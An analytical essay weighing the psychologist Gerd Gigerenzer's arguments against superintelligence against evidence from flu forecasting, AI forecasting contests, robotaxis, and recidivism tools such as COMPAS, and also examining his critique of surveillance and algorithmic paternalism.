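# Gerd Gigerenzer's skepticism about superintelligence and about stories of AI doom and utopia

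## Who is Gerd Gigerenzer, and what does he say about superintelligence?

Gerd Gigerenzer is a German psychologist who studies how people make decisions with little time and incomplete information. He earned his doctorate in Munich in 1977, taught at Konstanz, Salzburg and Chicago, and in 1997 became a director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Since 2008 he has also directed the Harding Center for Risk Literacy, now part of the University of Potsdam. He defines risk literacy as the ability to understand statistics and uncertainty well enough to make informed decisions. He became a vice president of the European Research Council at the start of 2024, according to *The walls of the foyer were a riot of colors* (2025), an interview with LMU, his old university.

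Gigerenzer joined the debate about the future of AI with his 2022 book, *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*. He treats superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, as a fiction. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more modest idea of an AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. AI-risk proponents, who argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, often see AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), for instance, draw on the mathematician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom to trace a path from current AI to an intelligence vastly exceeding humanity's. Gigerenzer doubts that today's technology is on any such path. His reasons come from his research on human minds, most of which he did before the debate about chatbots began.

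### Heuristics, risk and uncertainty

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that deliberately ignores some of the available information. Gigerenzer's favourite example, which he gave again in Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, is the economist Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel Memorial Prize for a method of calculating the best mix of investments. The method requires estimates of each asset's future average return, how much that return varies, and how it moves with every other asset's return. For 50 assets, that means 1,325 estimates, all of which have to come from past data. For his own retirement savings, Markowitz ignored the method and divided his money equally among the options, a rule known as 1/N. Gigerenzer adds that in some studies 1/N earned more than the optimising method.

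A simple rule can do better by using less information because of what statisticians call the bias–variance trade-off. Leaving aside pure noise, a model's expected squared error is the square of its bias (how far its predictions miss on average) plus its variance (how much its predictions change depending on the data it learned from). A complex model can have lower bias, but its variance goes up when data are scarce or unrepresentative. The 1/N rule has bias but no variance, because it estimates nothing. Whether it does better than a complex model depends on the situation, and Gigerenzer calls the fit between a rule and its environment "ecological rationality". He took the idea from Herbert Simon, the American social scientist and AI pioneer, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors.

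He also relies on an older distinction, between risk and uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. In a situation of risk, all outcomes and their probabilities are known, as in roulette. In a situation of uncertainty, not all outcomes or probabilities can be known in advance. Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped to found modern decision theory, gave the example of planning a picnic and thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to such cases. Gigerenzer goes further in *The rationality wars* (2024), his own history of the field, and argues that under uncertainty nobody can meaningfully assign probabilities, even subjective ones.

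Both ideas shape his view of AI. Simon wanted to make computers intelligent by finding the heuristics human experts use and programming them in. In 1958 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue won through sheer speed of calculation. Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, said it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way". In *Psychological AI* (2023), Gigerenzer argues that Simon overlooked how stable chess is. He bases his "stable-world principle" on this: complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations with plentiful data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty.

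### The dispute with Kahneman

In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that heuristics lead people into systematic errors. Their best-known example is Linda, a woman whose description suggests that she is a feminist but not that she is a bank teller. Most people say she is more likely to be "bank teller and feminist" than "bank teller". This is an error because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

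Gigerenzer replied that the fault lay largely in the question, an argument he took to Tversky's own department at Stanford in February 1990. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible or supported by the evidence. When researchers instead ask how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists, the error largely disappears. The experiments partly support both sides, because people do make the error when the question is worded as Tversky and Kahneman put it.

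Gigerenzer calls his history of this quarrel "a personal view of a contestant". Kahneman, the other contestant, wrote much less about it. The blogger Jason Collins reports in *Kahneman’s optimistic view of the mind* that Gigerenzer's name occurs six times in Kahneman's bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, always in the notes or the index. The Behavioural Insights Team, which the British government set up to apply this kind of psychology to policy, was puzzled by press talk of a "debunking" and said it had great regard for both men.

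The dispute became political through a chain of reasoning that Gigerenzer calls the irrationality argument, which he set out in 2018 in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*. The argument is that people's intuitions are systematically biased, that education can hardly correct the biases, that the biases harm people's wealth, health or happiness, and that governments should therefore "nudge" people toward better behaviour. A nudge steers people without forcing them, for example by registering everyone as an organ donor unless they object.

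He disputes every link in this argument. Against the first, he cites Linda and similar cases. Against the second, he cites his own teaching. About 80% of 1,000 gynaecologists in his courses could not work out what a positive mammogram meant for a woman's chance of having breast cancer, but almost all of them could after an hour's instruction. (He does not report there how long the improvement lasted.) As for harm, he and two colleagues went through more than a thousand articles and found no evidence that violating the textbook rules of rationality harms people in practice, though few of those studies may have set out to measure harm. On nudging itself, he cites a comparison of 17 countries that presume consent to organ donation with 18 that do not, which found no difference in actual donation rates.

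His alternative to nudging is "boosting", a term also used by his Max Planck colleague Ralph Hertwig. It means giving people the skill to choose well and leaving the choice to them. Gigerenzer (2015) suggests that nudging is popular partly because it developed in the United States, where, he writes, people largely regard public education as a failure.

### Two camps and one premise

If being rational simply means following the rules of logic and probability, a computer can do it faster and more exactly than any person, and human psychology looks obsolete at best and a source of error at worst. Gigerenzer draws this connection between rationality and AI in *Psychological AI*, with Kahneman as his main example. In a passage of the 2022 book that reappeared as *From the Page* (2025), he quotes Kahneman on what AI might leave for human beings as saying "I don't see any reason to set limits on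 what AI can do". Kahneman also advised replacing humans with algorithms "whenever possible". Gigerenzer thinks human judgment is often well suited to an uncertain world, so he expects machines to continue to depend on it.

He frames the public debate the same way. Evan Nesterak, who interviewed him for Behavioral Scientist's *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, describes two opposing camps in Gigerenzer's book. The tech-saviour camp believes that algorithms will inevitably surpass us and that this is good news. The doomsday camp believes that a superintelligence will eventually wipe us out. Both assume that algorithms know better than humans, or soon will. Gigerenzer rejects this premise. Algorithms do better at some things and worse at others, and he wants people to learn which.

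The framing works better against the enthusiasts than against the doomsday camp. If someone wants judges to follow a piece of software today, evidence that it does no better than the judges is enough to refute them. People who warn about AI risk can accept that current systems are poor at forecasting human behaviour, because they are worried about later systems, which would only have to beat people at enough things to get out of control. Present failures therefore count against them only if there is some reason to think those failures are permanent.

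### Four claims that travel together

Gigerenzer does offer such a reason, but he usually offers it in one breath with three other claims that need different evidence.

One is the technical claim that present AI will not become superintelligent. He told Nesterak that a deep neural network is a sophisticated form of regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a formula to data, and that it "will never turn itself into a super intelligence". He does not rule out intelligent machines, though. In the Fractal interview he rejects deep learning as "the route to true intelligence" and says the way forward is to give AI the causal thinking, intuitive psychology and intuitive physics that he thinks it lacks.

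He also claims that enthusiasts and doomsayers alike overrate algorithms. This is about accuracy, and researchers can check it one application at a time.

Gigerenzer also claims that stories about superintelligence distract people from present harms, especially surveillance. Whether this is true depends on what the public and politicians pay attention to, not on how neural networks work.

Finally, he proposes better-informed citizens as a remedy, which applies boosting to technology. "Smart technology needs smart citizens," he says in BCG Henderson Institute's *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World with Gerd Gigerenzer*. His own work gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. When he explains why Spain has the highest rate of organ donors, he gives much of the credit to money for hospitals, a well-run transplant network and trained staff, with public education as one factor among several.

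A reader can accept any of these claims and reject the others. Someone can think that courts rely too much on software, that surveillance is the most urgent problem, and that a future AI might still be lethal. The way Gigerenzer talks makes this easy to miss. In the LMU interview he recalled that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had contradicted a claim of Musk's and asserted the opposite a day later. He took this to show how easily owners can manipulate such systems, and concluded that people should not get "worked up by the story of an all-powerful superintelligence". That conclusion does not follow, because the episode is decent evidence about who controls a chatbot in 2025 but very little evidence about whether anyone could control a much more capable successor.

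### His statements from 2022 to 2026

Gigerenzer made this argument before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The German edition of the book came out in 2021, according to the publication list in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Gerd Gigerenzer*, and the English edition followed in 2022. His typical examples at that time were algorithms that predict things like the spread of flu or whether a defendant will reoffend.

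In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Danny Lewis of *The Wall Street Journal* asked Gigerenzer whether algorithms were still just calculators. "What else would they be?" he answered (*A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*, 2023). He granted that they could now paint and construct text, but denied that they understood text as humans do. That July, in *Psychological AI*, he described GPT-4 as "basically counting" which passages of words follow which others. In 2024 he published "AI in an uncertain world", a reply to a reviewer of his book, and co-wrote a paper with 32 other researchers on how generative AI might affect social inequality. In the August 2025 LMU interview, he called ChatGPT "a statistical machine".

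In the notes to the El Podcast episode *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, the host says Gigerenzer dismisses claims of imminent AGI as marketing hype and sees the deeper risk in "the dumbing-down of people". The notes also list translation with chess among the stable tasks where AI works, which is surprising because human language is so loosely defined. The episode is undated but appears to be from 2023 or later, since the host recommends a book Gigerenzer published in 2023.

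Gigerenzer's latest dated statement found in a search is a conversation with the podcaster Nathalie Nahai on 26 April 2026. *Intuition, Heuristics & Prediction* (Nahai, 2026) lists chapters on stable and unstable worlds, predictive policing, deepfakes and "tech oligarchs", but none on superintelligence or AGI.

After ChatGPT's release, Gigerenzer's examples changed more than his position. He discussed language models alongside prediction algorithms, and gave more attention to whether a machine understands what it writes and to the people who own the systems. His account of neural networks stayed the same, whether he called them regressions, calculating machines or statistical machines, and he 
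proposed the same remedy.

He seems never to have given a probability or a date for AGI. The closest he has come is a prediction about cars. In the Fractal interview he said that "Level 5" vehicles, which would drive safely under all conditions without any human backup, will not arrive, and that people will instead get cars that drive themselves in restricted areas. Not giving a number for AGI fits his theory. He thinks probabilities have no meaning under uncertainty, and the future of AI is a clear case of uncertainty in his sense, so he would consider a figure such as "10% by 2035" false precision. But saying that superintelligence will never arrive is also a forecast, and it leaves less room for surprise than any probability above zero. To justify it, he needs an argument that something in the nature of neural networks rules superintelligence out, beyond a record of what algorithms have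 failed at so far.

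## Why does he think AI will not become superintelligent, and has the record borne him out?

Gigerenzer's main reason is the stable-world principle, which he applies beyond the algorithms of 2022. In *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, a Behavioral Scientist extract from his book, he considers the objection that algorithms have become far bigger and better, and answers that the principle covers "all algorithms that use the past to predict an indeterminable future". His second argument is about what a neural network is, and would apply even in a stable world.

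### Bias, variance and a world that changes

The statistical case for the principle is the bias–variance trade-off, which Gigerenzer writes in his slides as:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose 2% of doctor visits next week will be for flu. A crude rule that always predicts 1.8% has a bias of 0.2 percentage points and no variance, so its squared error is 0.04, leaving aside noise, the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A flexible model is right on average, but its prediction depends on which past years it learned from and typically strays by 0.3 points. Its variance, and therefore its squared error, is 0.09, so the crude rule is more accurate. With nine times as much data of the same kind, the flexible model's variance falls to about 0.01, and it becomes more accurate than the crude rule.

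Then a new virus arrives, the old patterns no longer hold, and the flexible model's average answer is off by 0.5. That adds 0.25 to its squared error, and no amount of data from before the virus will remove it. More data can remove the error from variance, so if anything in the formula permanently limits AI, it has to be the error that arises when the future stops resembling the past.

### Google Flu Trends

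Gigerenzer's favourite evidence is a Google project that estimated the current level of flu from what people typed into the search engine. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), which Gigerenzer co-wrote, describes the project and tests the result. Google's engineers chose 45 search terms out of about 50 million and combined them to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007. The following year, its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

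Google's flu model had learned that flu comes in winter, so it missed the swine flu outbreak in spring 2009. Google responded by raising the number of search terms in the model to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. After two more updates, Google shut the project down in 2015.

The four researchers compared Google's estimates with the recency heuristic, which uses only the most recent observation to predict the next one. In this case, it predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic's mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, and that of Google Flu Trends was 0.38. Because the CDC later revises its figures, the researchers also ran the test on the initial reports, which a forecaster would have had at the time. The heuristic's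 error was then 0.27 and Google's was 0.42, although a linear regression on last week's figure did slightly better than the heuristic, at 0.24.

So one data point did beat big data, but it is less clear that simplicity was the reason. The heuristic's error is, by definition, the average weekly change in flu visits, which is usually small. When the researchers used the previous year's figure instead, the error rose to 0.73. Google's model didn't use the latest CDC figure, so it may have done worse because it left out the best single predictor. Katsikopoulos and colleagues concede that the cause is hard to determine, partly because Google kept the algorithm secret.

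In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the econometrician Jennifer Castle doubts that simplicity as such makes forecasts accurate and asks whether adaptability does. She analysed a series whose average level shifts without the forecaster noticing. In the period after the shift, the recency heuristic has no expected bias, while the model that was optimal before the shift is biased. The heuristic does well because it drops the old level at once, and a complex model that updates fast enough might do the same. In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) accept that the relationship between simplicity and adaptability is an open question.

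### Flu models that beat the recency heuristic

Yang, Santillana and Kou had already built a model of the kind Castle had in mind, described in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015). The model, ARGO, combined Google searches with past CDC figures. It relearned its weights from the latest two years of data and kept only the most useful search terms, on average 14 out of 100. From 2009 to 2015 its mean absolute error was about 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.20 for copying last week's figure and 0.37 for Google Flu Trends. Its advantage over the copying rule was even larger during the swine flu outbreak, although it underestimated flu at the start and took a week to correct the error.

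This was a retrospective test, though Yang and colleagues gave the model only the data available at each date. Gigerenzer could also point out that ARGO used fewer search terms than Google did. But ARGO is much more complex than a forecast based on one data point, and it used big data in the case he presents as a defeat for big data.

Better evidence comes from FluSight, a forecasting contest that the CDC has run since 2013. Each week, academic and industry teams forecast flu hospital admissions up to about four weeks ahead. The CDC scores them against a baseline very close to the recency heuristic. The baseline's central forecast is last week's figure, with a range around it based on past weekly changes. Lower scores are better, and forecasts score lower when they are close to the actual figure and give ranges of the right width.

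The early results partly support Gigerenzer. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, found that only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. But the ensemble, which is the median of the teams' forecasts, beat the baseline by 18% and then by 23%. It has continued to do so. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, report national scores for three seasons, in which the baseline's score was 1.43, 1.36 and 1.78 times the ensemble's (lower is better). The gap was widest in 2024–25, a season with several peaks and rapid changes, although complex models should have lost their advantage in such conditions according to the stable-world principle.

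Still, all the models forecast less well when conditions changed rapidly. In the ensemble's worst week of the 2022–23 season, its 95% ranges for the following week contained the true figure in only 29% of states and territories. The ensemble also combines its models' forecasts with a simple rule, the median. Frutos and colleagues tried giving more weight to models that had done well recently. This often helped, but no weighting method was consistently best, and they suggest that the unweighted median may be preferable for now. The median is similar to the equal-shares rule Markowitz used for his retirement savings, although here it is applied to complex models.

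Deep learning has a shorter and more erratic record in the contest. Gigerenzer told Fractal that there was "no evidence" it could do better than simple rules under uncertainty. Lemaitre and Lessler (2026) describe a counterexample in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*. Their system treats a flu season as an image and fills in the missing part, much as an image generator would. They had only 20 real flu samples, so they added 1,240 simulated ones. In 2023–24 the system finished 24th of 27 on the main score and did worse than the baseline. In 2024–25 it came first of 36, although it was badly overconfident, and its 90% ranges contained the truth only 53% of the time.

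AI can also write the forecasting models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes one system that does this. In a retrospective test on the 2024–25 season, its COVID-19 models had an average score of 26, against 29 for the official ensemble.

*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compares 16 weekly betting markets on flu hospitalisations, from January to May 2026, with the FluSight ensemble of forecasting models. The ensemble beat the markets on every score, and the best mixture of the two gave the markets no weight. Sixteen markets is a small sample, and some traders may have used software. Still, these results show no special human ability to handle uncertainty.

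### "Psychological AI"

Gigerenzer proposes to improve machines through "psychological AI", an approach he traces to Herbert Simon. Gigerenzer defines it as using insights from psychology to design algorithms, mainly for decisions under uncertainty. His first example is the recency heuristic. Another draws on the finding that people remember less precise numbers better, which he applies to algorithms that predict reoffending.

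There is good evidence for some of these rules. Managers at an airline and a clothing company treated a customer as lost after nine months without a purchase. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, this rule was wrong about 23% of the airline's customers, while a standard statistical model was wrong about 27%. For the clothing company, the error rates were 17% and 25%, and at an online CD retailer the two methods tied. They also cite a review of 97 comparisons in which complex forecasting models had, on average, 27% more error than simple ones. They praise the historian Allan Lichtman's checklist for predicting US presidential elections too, but Lichtman wrongly picked Kamala Harris in 2024.

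However, none of this shows a limit to what AI can do. The recency heuristic is an algorithm, and a computer can run it as well as a person can. The flu study compared two algorithms and included no human forecasters. If simple rules work best under uncertainty, a capable AI could use them. Gigerenzer's best reply would be that choosing the right rule for a situation takes judgment that machines lack. That may be true, but it does not follow from the argument about bias and variance, and testing it would require comparing AI with good human forecasters.

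### A car with a million horsepower

His other argument, which doesn't depend on forecasting contests, is that a deep neural network is only a form of regression. Speaking to Behavioral Scientist, he compared such a network to a car, which will go faster with thousands or millions of horsepower but is "still a car".

It is fair to describe a neural network as a regression. A network computes an output from an input and a set of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers to shrink the gap between the outputs and some target. Ordinary linear regression does this too, but it can only produce weighted sums of its inputs. A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired, though training is not guaranteed to find a useful function. Calling a network a regression therefore describes how engineers set its numbers, but rules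 out very little about what the finished network can do. Developers also now train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. The target is then a solved problem, and the solution need not be anything people have written before.

The car comparison has another problem. Superintelligence is a matter of performance, so an AI could be superintelligent and still be the same kind of machine, just as a car can be the fastest vehicle on the road and still be a car.

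Gigerenzer seems to think that machines lack understanding. The notes to the El Podcast episode include the quotation "Large language models work by correlations between words; that's not understanding." He told Fractal that a child can recognise American school buses after seeing one or a few, while a network needs thousands of pictures and can still mistake a pattern of yellow stripes for a bus. These are real differences in how people and image-recognition networks learn. They would limit what AI can achieve if some important tasks require human-like understanding. In that case, machines should keep failing at those tasks, which one can check. If they stop failing, they may still lack understanding in Gigerenzer's sense, but that would no longer prevent superintelligence.

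### Mathematics and world events

AI systems have now proved famous conjectures in mathematics. This is quite consistent with the stable-world principle, because the rules of mathematics do not change and a proof is either valid or not. But it is hard to reconcile with Gigerenzer's claim to Fractal that more computing power makes algorithms "faster but not smarter". Mathematicians had also searched for these proofs and failed to find them. Even if finding a proof is only a very fast search, as he could argue, it is hard to think of an achievement that would count as smarter if this one does not.

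Forecasting world events is a harder test, because social and political questions are full of uncertainty in Gigerenzer's sense. In the Fractal interview, he advised keeping current AI away from uncertain situations and solving such problems oneself. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest at the forecasting platform Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals were ahead. The early results supported him, with the bots scoring −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. But in spring 2026 they scored −1.25, and in the summer −0.26, a gap much too small to distinguish from chance. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking.

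Results on ForecastBench, another test, look similar. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems have probably matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. It argues in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems rely on market prices and so will follow the market when it overreacts. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures traders swung toward betting that US interest rates would stop rising. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. The company adds that AI has not matched its forecasters in work for clients, but it says that sample is small.

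The objection has some force. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market price they were given, after correcting for the number of tests. The 527 include the superforecasters' median forecast, so the result does not show that humans have an edge. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says they are now close. He changed his mind partly because of their success with open mathematical problems.

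Matching people at forecasting does not amount to superintelligence. AI and people may both be limited by noise, the part of the formula that nobody can reduce. In that case, even a superintelligence would forecast elections only a little better than a good human does, and Gigerenzer would have a point about the limits of prediction. But the same limits apply to people, so they don't support the idea that human intelligence has an advantage under uncertainty.

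Long, open-ended work by AI agents is harder to classify. A software project can be uncertain because its goals are vague or unexpected problems arise. But an agent can run its code and see whether it works, and this steady feedback makes programming more like chess than like running a company or negotiating a treaty. Success at programming is therefore weaker evidence against Gigerenzer's view than success at those other jobs would be.

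### Driving

Gigerenzer predicted that Level 5 cars will not arrive and that cities would rebuild their roads to suit Level 4 cars, which drive themselves only in restricted areas. In a hostile review of the book, the pseudonymous blogger Performative Bafflement quotes the passage, which gives the example of "wired highways from which human drivers are banned", and reads it as a denial that self-driving cars would ever exist. The blogger objects that people could already book a ride in one when Gigerenzer was writing. This criticism is unfair because those were Level 4 cars, which Gigerenzer expected.

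The prediction about Level 5 has held so far, as robotaxis still work only in areas that their operators have chosen and prepared for. The prediction about roads has held up less well. Waymo's cars drive on ordinary city streets among cyclists, pedestrians and human drivers, who did not have to be banned first. The blogger cites findings that, per mile, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with injuries and 57% fewer crashes reported to the police than human drivers. Those figures date from 2023 and come from Waymo's own research, so they are weak evidence about the robotaxis of 2026. Even so, Gigerenzer had argued that such cars would need a specially stable environment partly because human drivers are unpredictable, and the cars have coped with much more of that unpredictability than he expected.

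### Could anything refute the principle?

Gigerenzer could reply that a mapped city district is a stable environment after all. But if a task counts as stable once AI has mastered it, no AI success can count against the principle. The principle then also cannot be used to predict what AI will fail at next, and Gigerenzer needs such predictions to rule out superintelligence. Translation is the clearest example of this general problem. The notes for El Podcast class it as a stable task, although language keeps changing. In the book, as the blogger quotes it, Gigerenzer called even a good translation system without understanding an "idiot savant".

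Avoiding this problem requires judging how stable a task is before looking at the results. Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest something like this when they call for a map of the situations in which complex and simple methods each do better. They also cite an older finding that economists beat simple rules at predicting government spending, which is very stable, but lost to them on interest rates, which are volatile. The two did about equally well on economic growth, which lies in between. Anyone can measure volatility in advance, so the results could have contradicted this pattern.

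Researchers could do the same for AI. They could fit a standard model to the early years of many data series, measure how much worse it does in later years, and rank the series by that drop in accuracy. If Gigerenzer is right, AI's lead over simple rules should shrink steadily as the drop gets larger, until the simple rules do better. The ranking would also have to account for how far ahead the forecasts look, since flu is quite stable from week to week but very unstable from year to year.

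Tasks that don't produce a series of numbers need a different method. Katsikopoulos and colleagues recommend testing a model on a population other than the one it learned from, such as a later period or another region. For translation, that could mean slang that people coined after the system's training ended. For driving, it could mean a city where the car has never driven and that no one has mapped for it. If AI did as well in these tests as it does in familiar conditions, Gigerenzer could no longer attribute its success to stable conditions.

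## Do stories of AI doom and utopia distract from present harms?

Even if Gigerenzer is wrong about what neural networks can become, he could still be right that talk of superintelligence distracts people from the harm that algorithms and their owners are doing now, which he describes in specific terms.

### The free coffeehouse

Gigerenzer starts with what the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman called the "original sin" of the internet, its reliance on personalised advertising. In the Behavioral Scientist interview, he compares the result to a coffeehouse that gives away its coffee. Its competitors go bankrupt, so everyone meets there. Microphones on the tables and cameras on the walls record every word, and salespeople keep interrupting with personalised offers. The coffeehouse is selling its guests as a product to advertisers, who are its customers.

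A company that makes money this way needs as much personal data as it can get, and it needs people to stay longer than they meant to. Gigerenzer uses the work of B. F. Skinner, the American psychologist who held that external rewards and punishments control behaviour, to explain how it keeps them there. People soon stop caring about a reward that comes every time, but an unpredictable one, such as a "like", keeps them checking. Psychologists call this intermittent reinforcement. Gigerenzer told LMU that Facebook was fairly relaxed in 2004, but that people did too little on it to satisfy advertisers, so the company introduced the newsfeed despite protests from hundreds of thousands of users. He thinks Skinner is a better guide than George Orwell's *1984* because nobody has to force people to use social media.

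Gigerenzer's remedy is to let people pay for online services with money instead of their data. This would probably help with social media, but his own examples suggest that it would not be enough. He complains about smart televisions that may record conversations in the living room, and about Hello Barbie, a doll that recorded what children confided in it. Families had paid for both products. A company can charge its customers and still profit from their data unless a law stops it.

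### China's social credit system

Gigerenzer sees Skinner's ideas at work in China too, with the state handing out the rewards. In 2022, he described about 44 cities testing a score that combined people's credit and criminal records, shopping and politics. Buying baby products raised the score, while buying certain video games or searching for "Dalai Lama" lowered it. People with high scores might get hospital treatment sooner, and tens of thousands with low scores had been kept from buying plane tickets.

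Scholars who study the system now describe it as much more fragmented. China has no single national score for its citizens. The travel bans are real, but they come mainly from a court blacklist of people who have not obeyed a judgment, such as an order to repay a debt. Some cities ran points schemes, mostly with modest rewards. The story about baby products and video games goes back to Sesame Credit, a commercial score from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. The Dalai Lama claim appears to have no documented basis. Gigerenzer's account combines the blacklist, the city schemes and the commercial score into a single system.

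None of this makes Chinese surveillance harmless, and Gigerenzer's main worry was about the West. He says the data broker Acxiom claims to hold up to 3,000 data points on each of about 50 million Germans, and that someone could easily turn such data into a single score. He may well be right, but this is a warning about what people might do with a technology in the future, which is slightly at odds with his objection to frightening stories about AI.

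### Government by algorithm

In the extract from his book, Gigerenzer defines "technological solutionism" as the belief that every social problem is a bug that an algorithm can fix. It leads to technological paternalism, his term for letting algorithms and their owners govern people's choices. He cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who hoped users would one day ask Google "What shall I do tomorrow?" and which job to take.

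This harm doesn't depend on superintelligence, or even on good algorithms. Gigerenzer says that if people follow the recommendations, the paternalists have won, however poor the recommendations are. He has the same worry about software that predicts crime for the police, which he says "doesn't work very well", and about software that advises judges.

### COMPAS

His standard example of the latter is COMPAS, which American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it uses 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents have ever been to jail, to produce a score from 1 to 10. Equivant, the company that owns it, keeps the formula secret. Police had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in 2013, and a Wisconsin judge cited COMPAS assessments to justify sentencing him to six years in prison.

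In 2018 Julia Dressel and the computer scientist Hany Farid used the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, to compare COMPAS's predictions with those of people who had no known experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online, each of whom read 50 short descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's age and sex, the charge and its severity, and three tallies of earlier offences.

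The average participant was right 62% of the time. When Dressel and Farid pooled the answers for each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%, statistically the same as COMPAS's 65.2%, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). They also built a model that used only age and the number of previous convictions, and it was right 67% of the time, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). About 48% of the defendants reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time.

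Gigerenzer takes this to show that courts are relying on an algorithm no better than "a bunch of badly paid workers", as he put it to Lewis. In a talk summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel instead said the point was that neither people nor the software predict reoffending well.

The study also made the task easier for people than it is in court. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in a hostile reply, *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, that participants saw almost only strong predictors of crime and learned after every answer whether they had been right. They could also earn a $5 bonus for getting more than 65% right, on top of a $1 fee. Judges read long files full of irrelevant detail and rarely find out what became of a defendant. Despite these advantages, they note, individual participants were less accurate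 than COMPAS by a small but statistically significant margin.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested these objections in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Under the original conditions they got nearly the original result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. When they asked about violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants went on to commit, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it.

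The 89% is less impressive than it looks, because predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime does just as well. A better test is to rank people by risk. In one set of 1,954 cases, participants read fuller descriptions and received no feedback. The half they considered riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison. The figure was 74% for an established checklist and 80% for a standard regression that Lin and colleagues fitted themselves.

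In 2023, Gigerenzer repeated the comparison with online workers without mentioning these results. They support him on one point, since an ordinary regression did better than the established tool. But he had told Behavioral Scientist's readers to keep their "fingers off these recidivism algorithms" and to train experts instead. If experts rarely learn how their predictions turned out, training alone seems unlikely to make them better than a simple formula.

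### Why he calls transparency a human right

The secrecy of COMPAS bothers Gigerenzer as much as its accuracy. He told Lewis that transparency "should be a human right", because people who can see how an algorithm works can start thinking for themselves again. Otherwise, he said, companies gain control over parts of people's lives by selling black-box algorithms, whose workings are secret or too complex for those affected to understand. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* discusses a Mr Rodríguez, who lost his chance of parole because of an error in a COMPAS assessment. A prisoner can hardly contest such an error without knowing how the score is calculated.

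In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer describes an alternative, a simple rule for predicting whether defendants will fail to appear in court. Defendants get 3 points if they are 18 to 20 years old, 2 points if they are 21 to 30, and 1 point if they are 31 to 50. One earlier failure to appear adds 2 points, and two or more add 3. Anyone who scores above 3.5 has to post bail. A 25-year-old who has never missed a court date scores 2 and is released without bail, but one earlier failure to appear would raise the score to 4 and require bail. In a test on 165,000 cases, the rule matched complex models that used 64 features and did better than the judges. Jongbin Jung and Sharad Goel, who helped devise the rule, were also among the researchers who found that algorithms usually beat people at predicting reoffending.

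Transparency does not reduce accuracy here. Gigerenzer calls the general trade-off between the two a "myth", but complex models sometimes predict better, as the flu forecasts showed. In those cases, a right to transparency would mean giving up some accuracy. Calling it a human right implies that societies should accept that loss, and he needs a moral argument for that as well as a statistical one.

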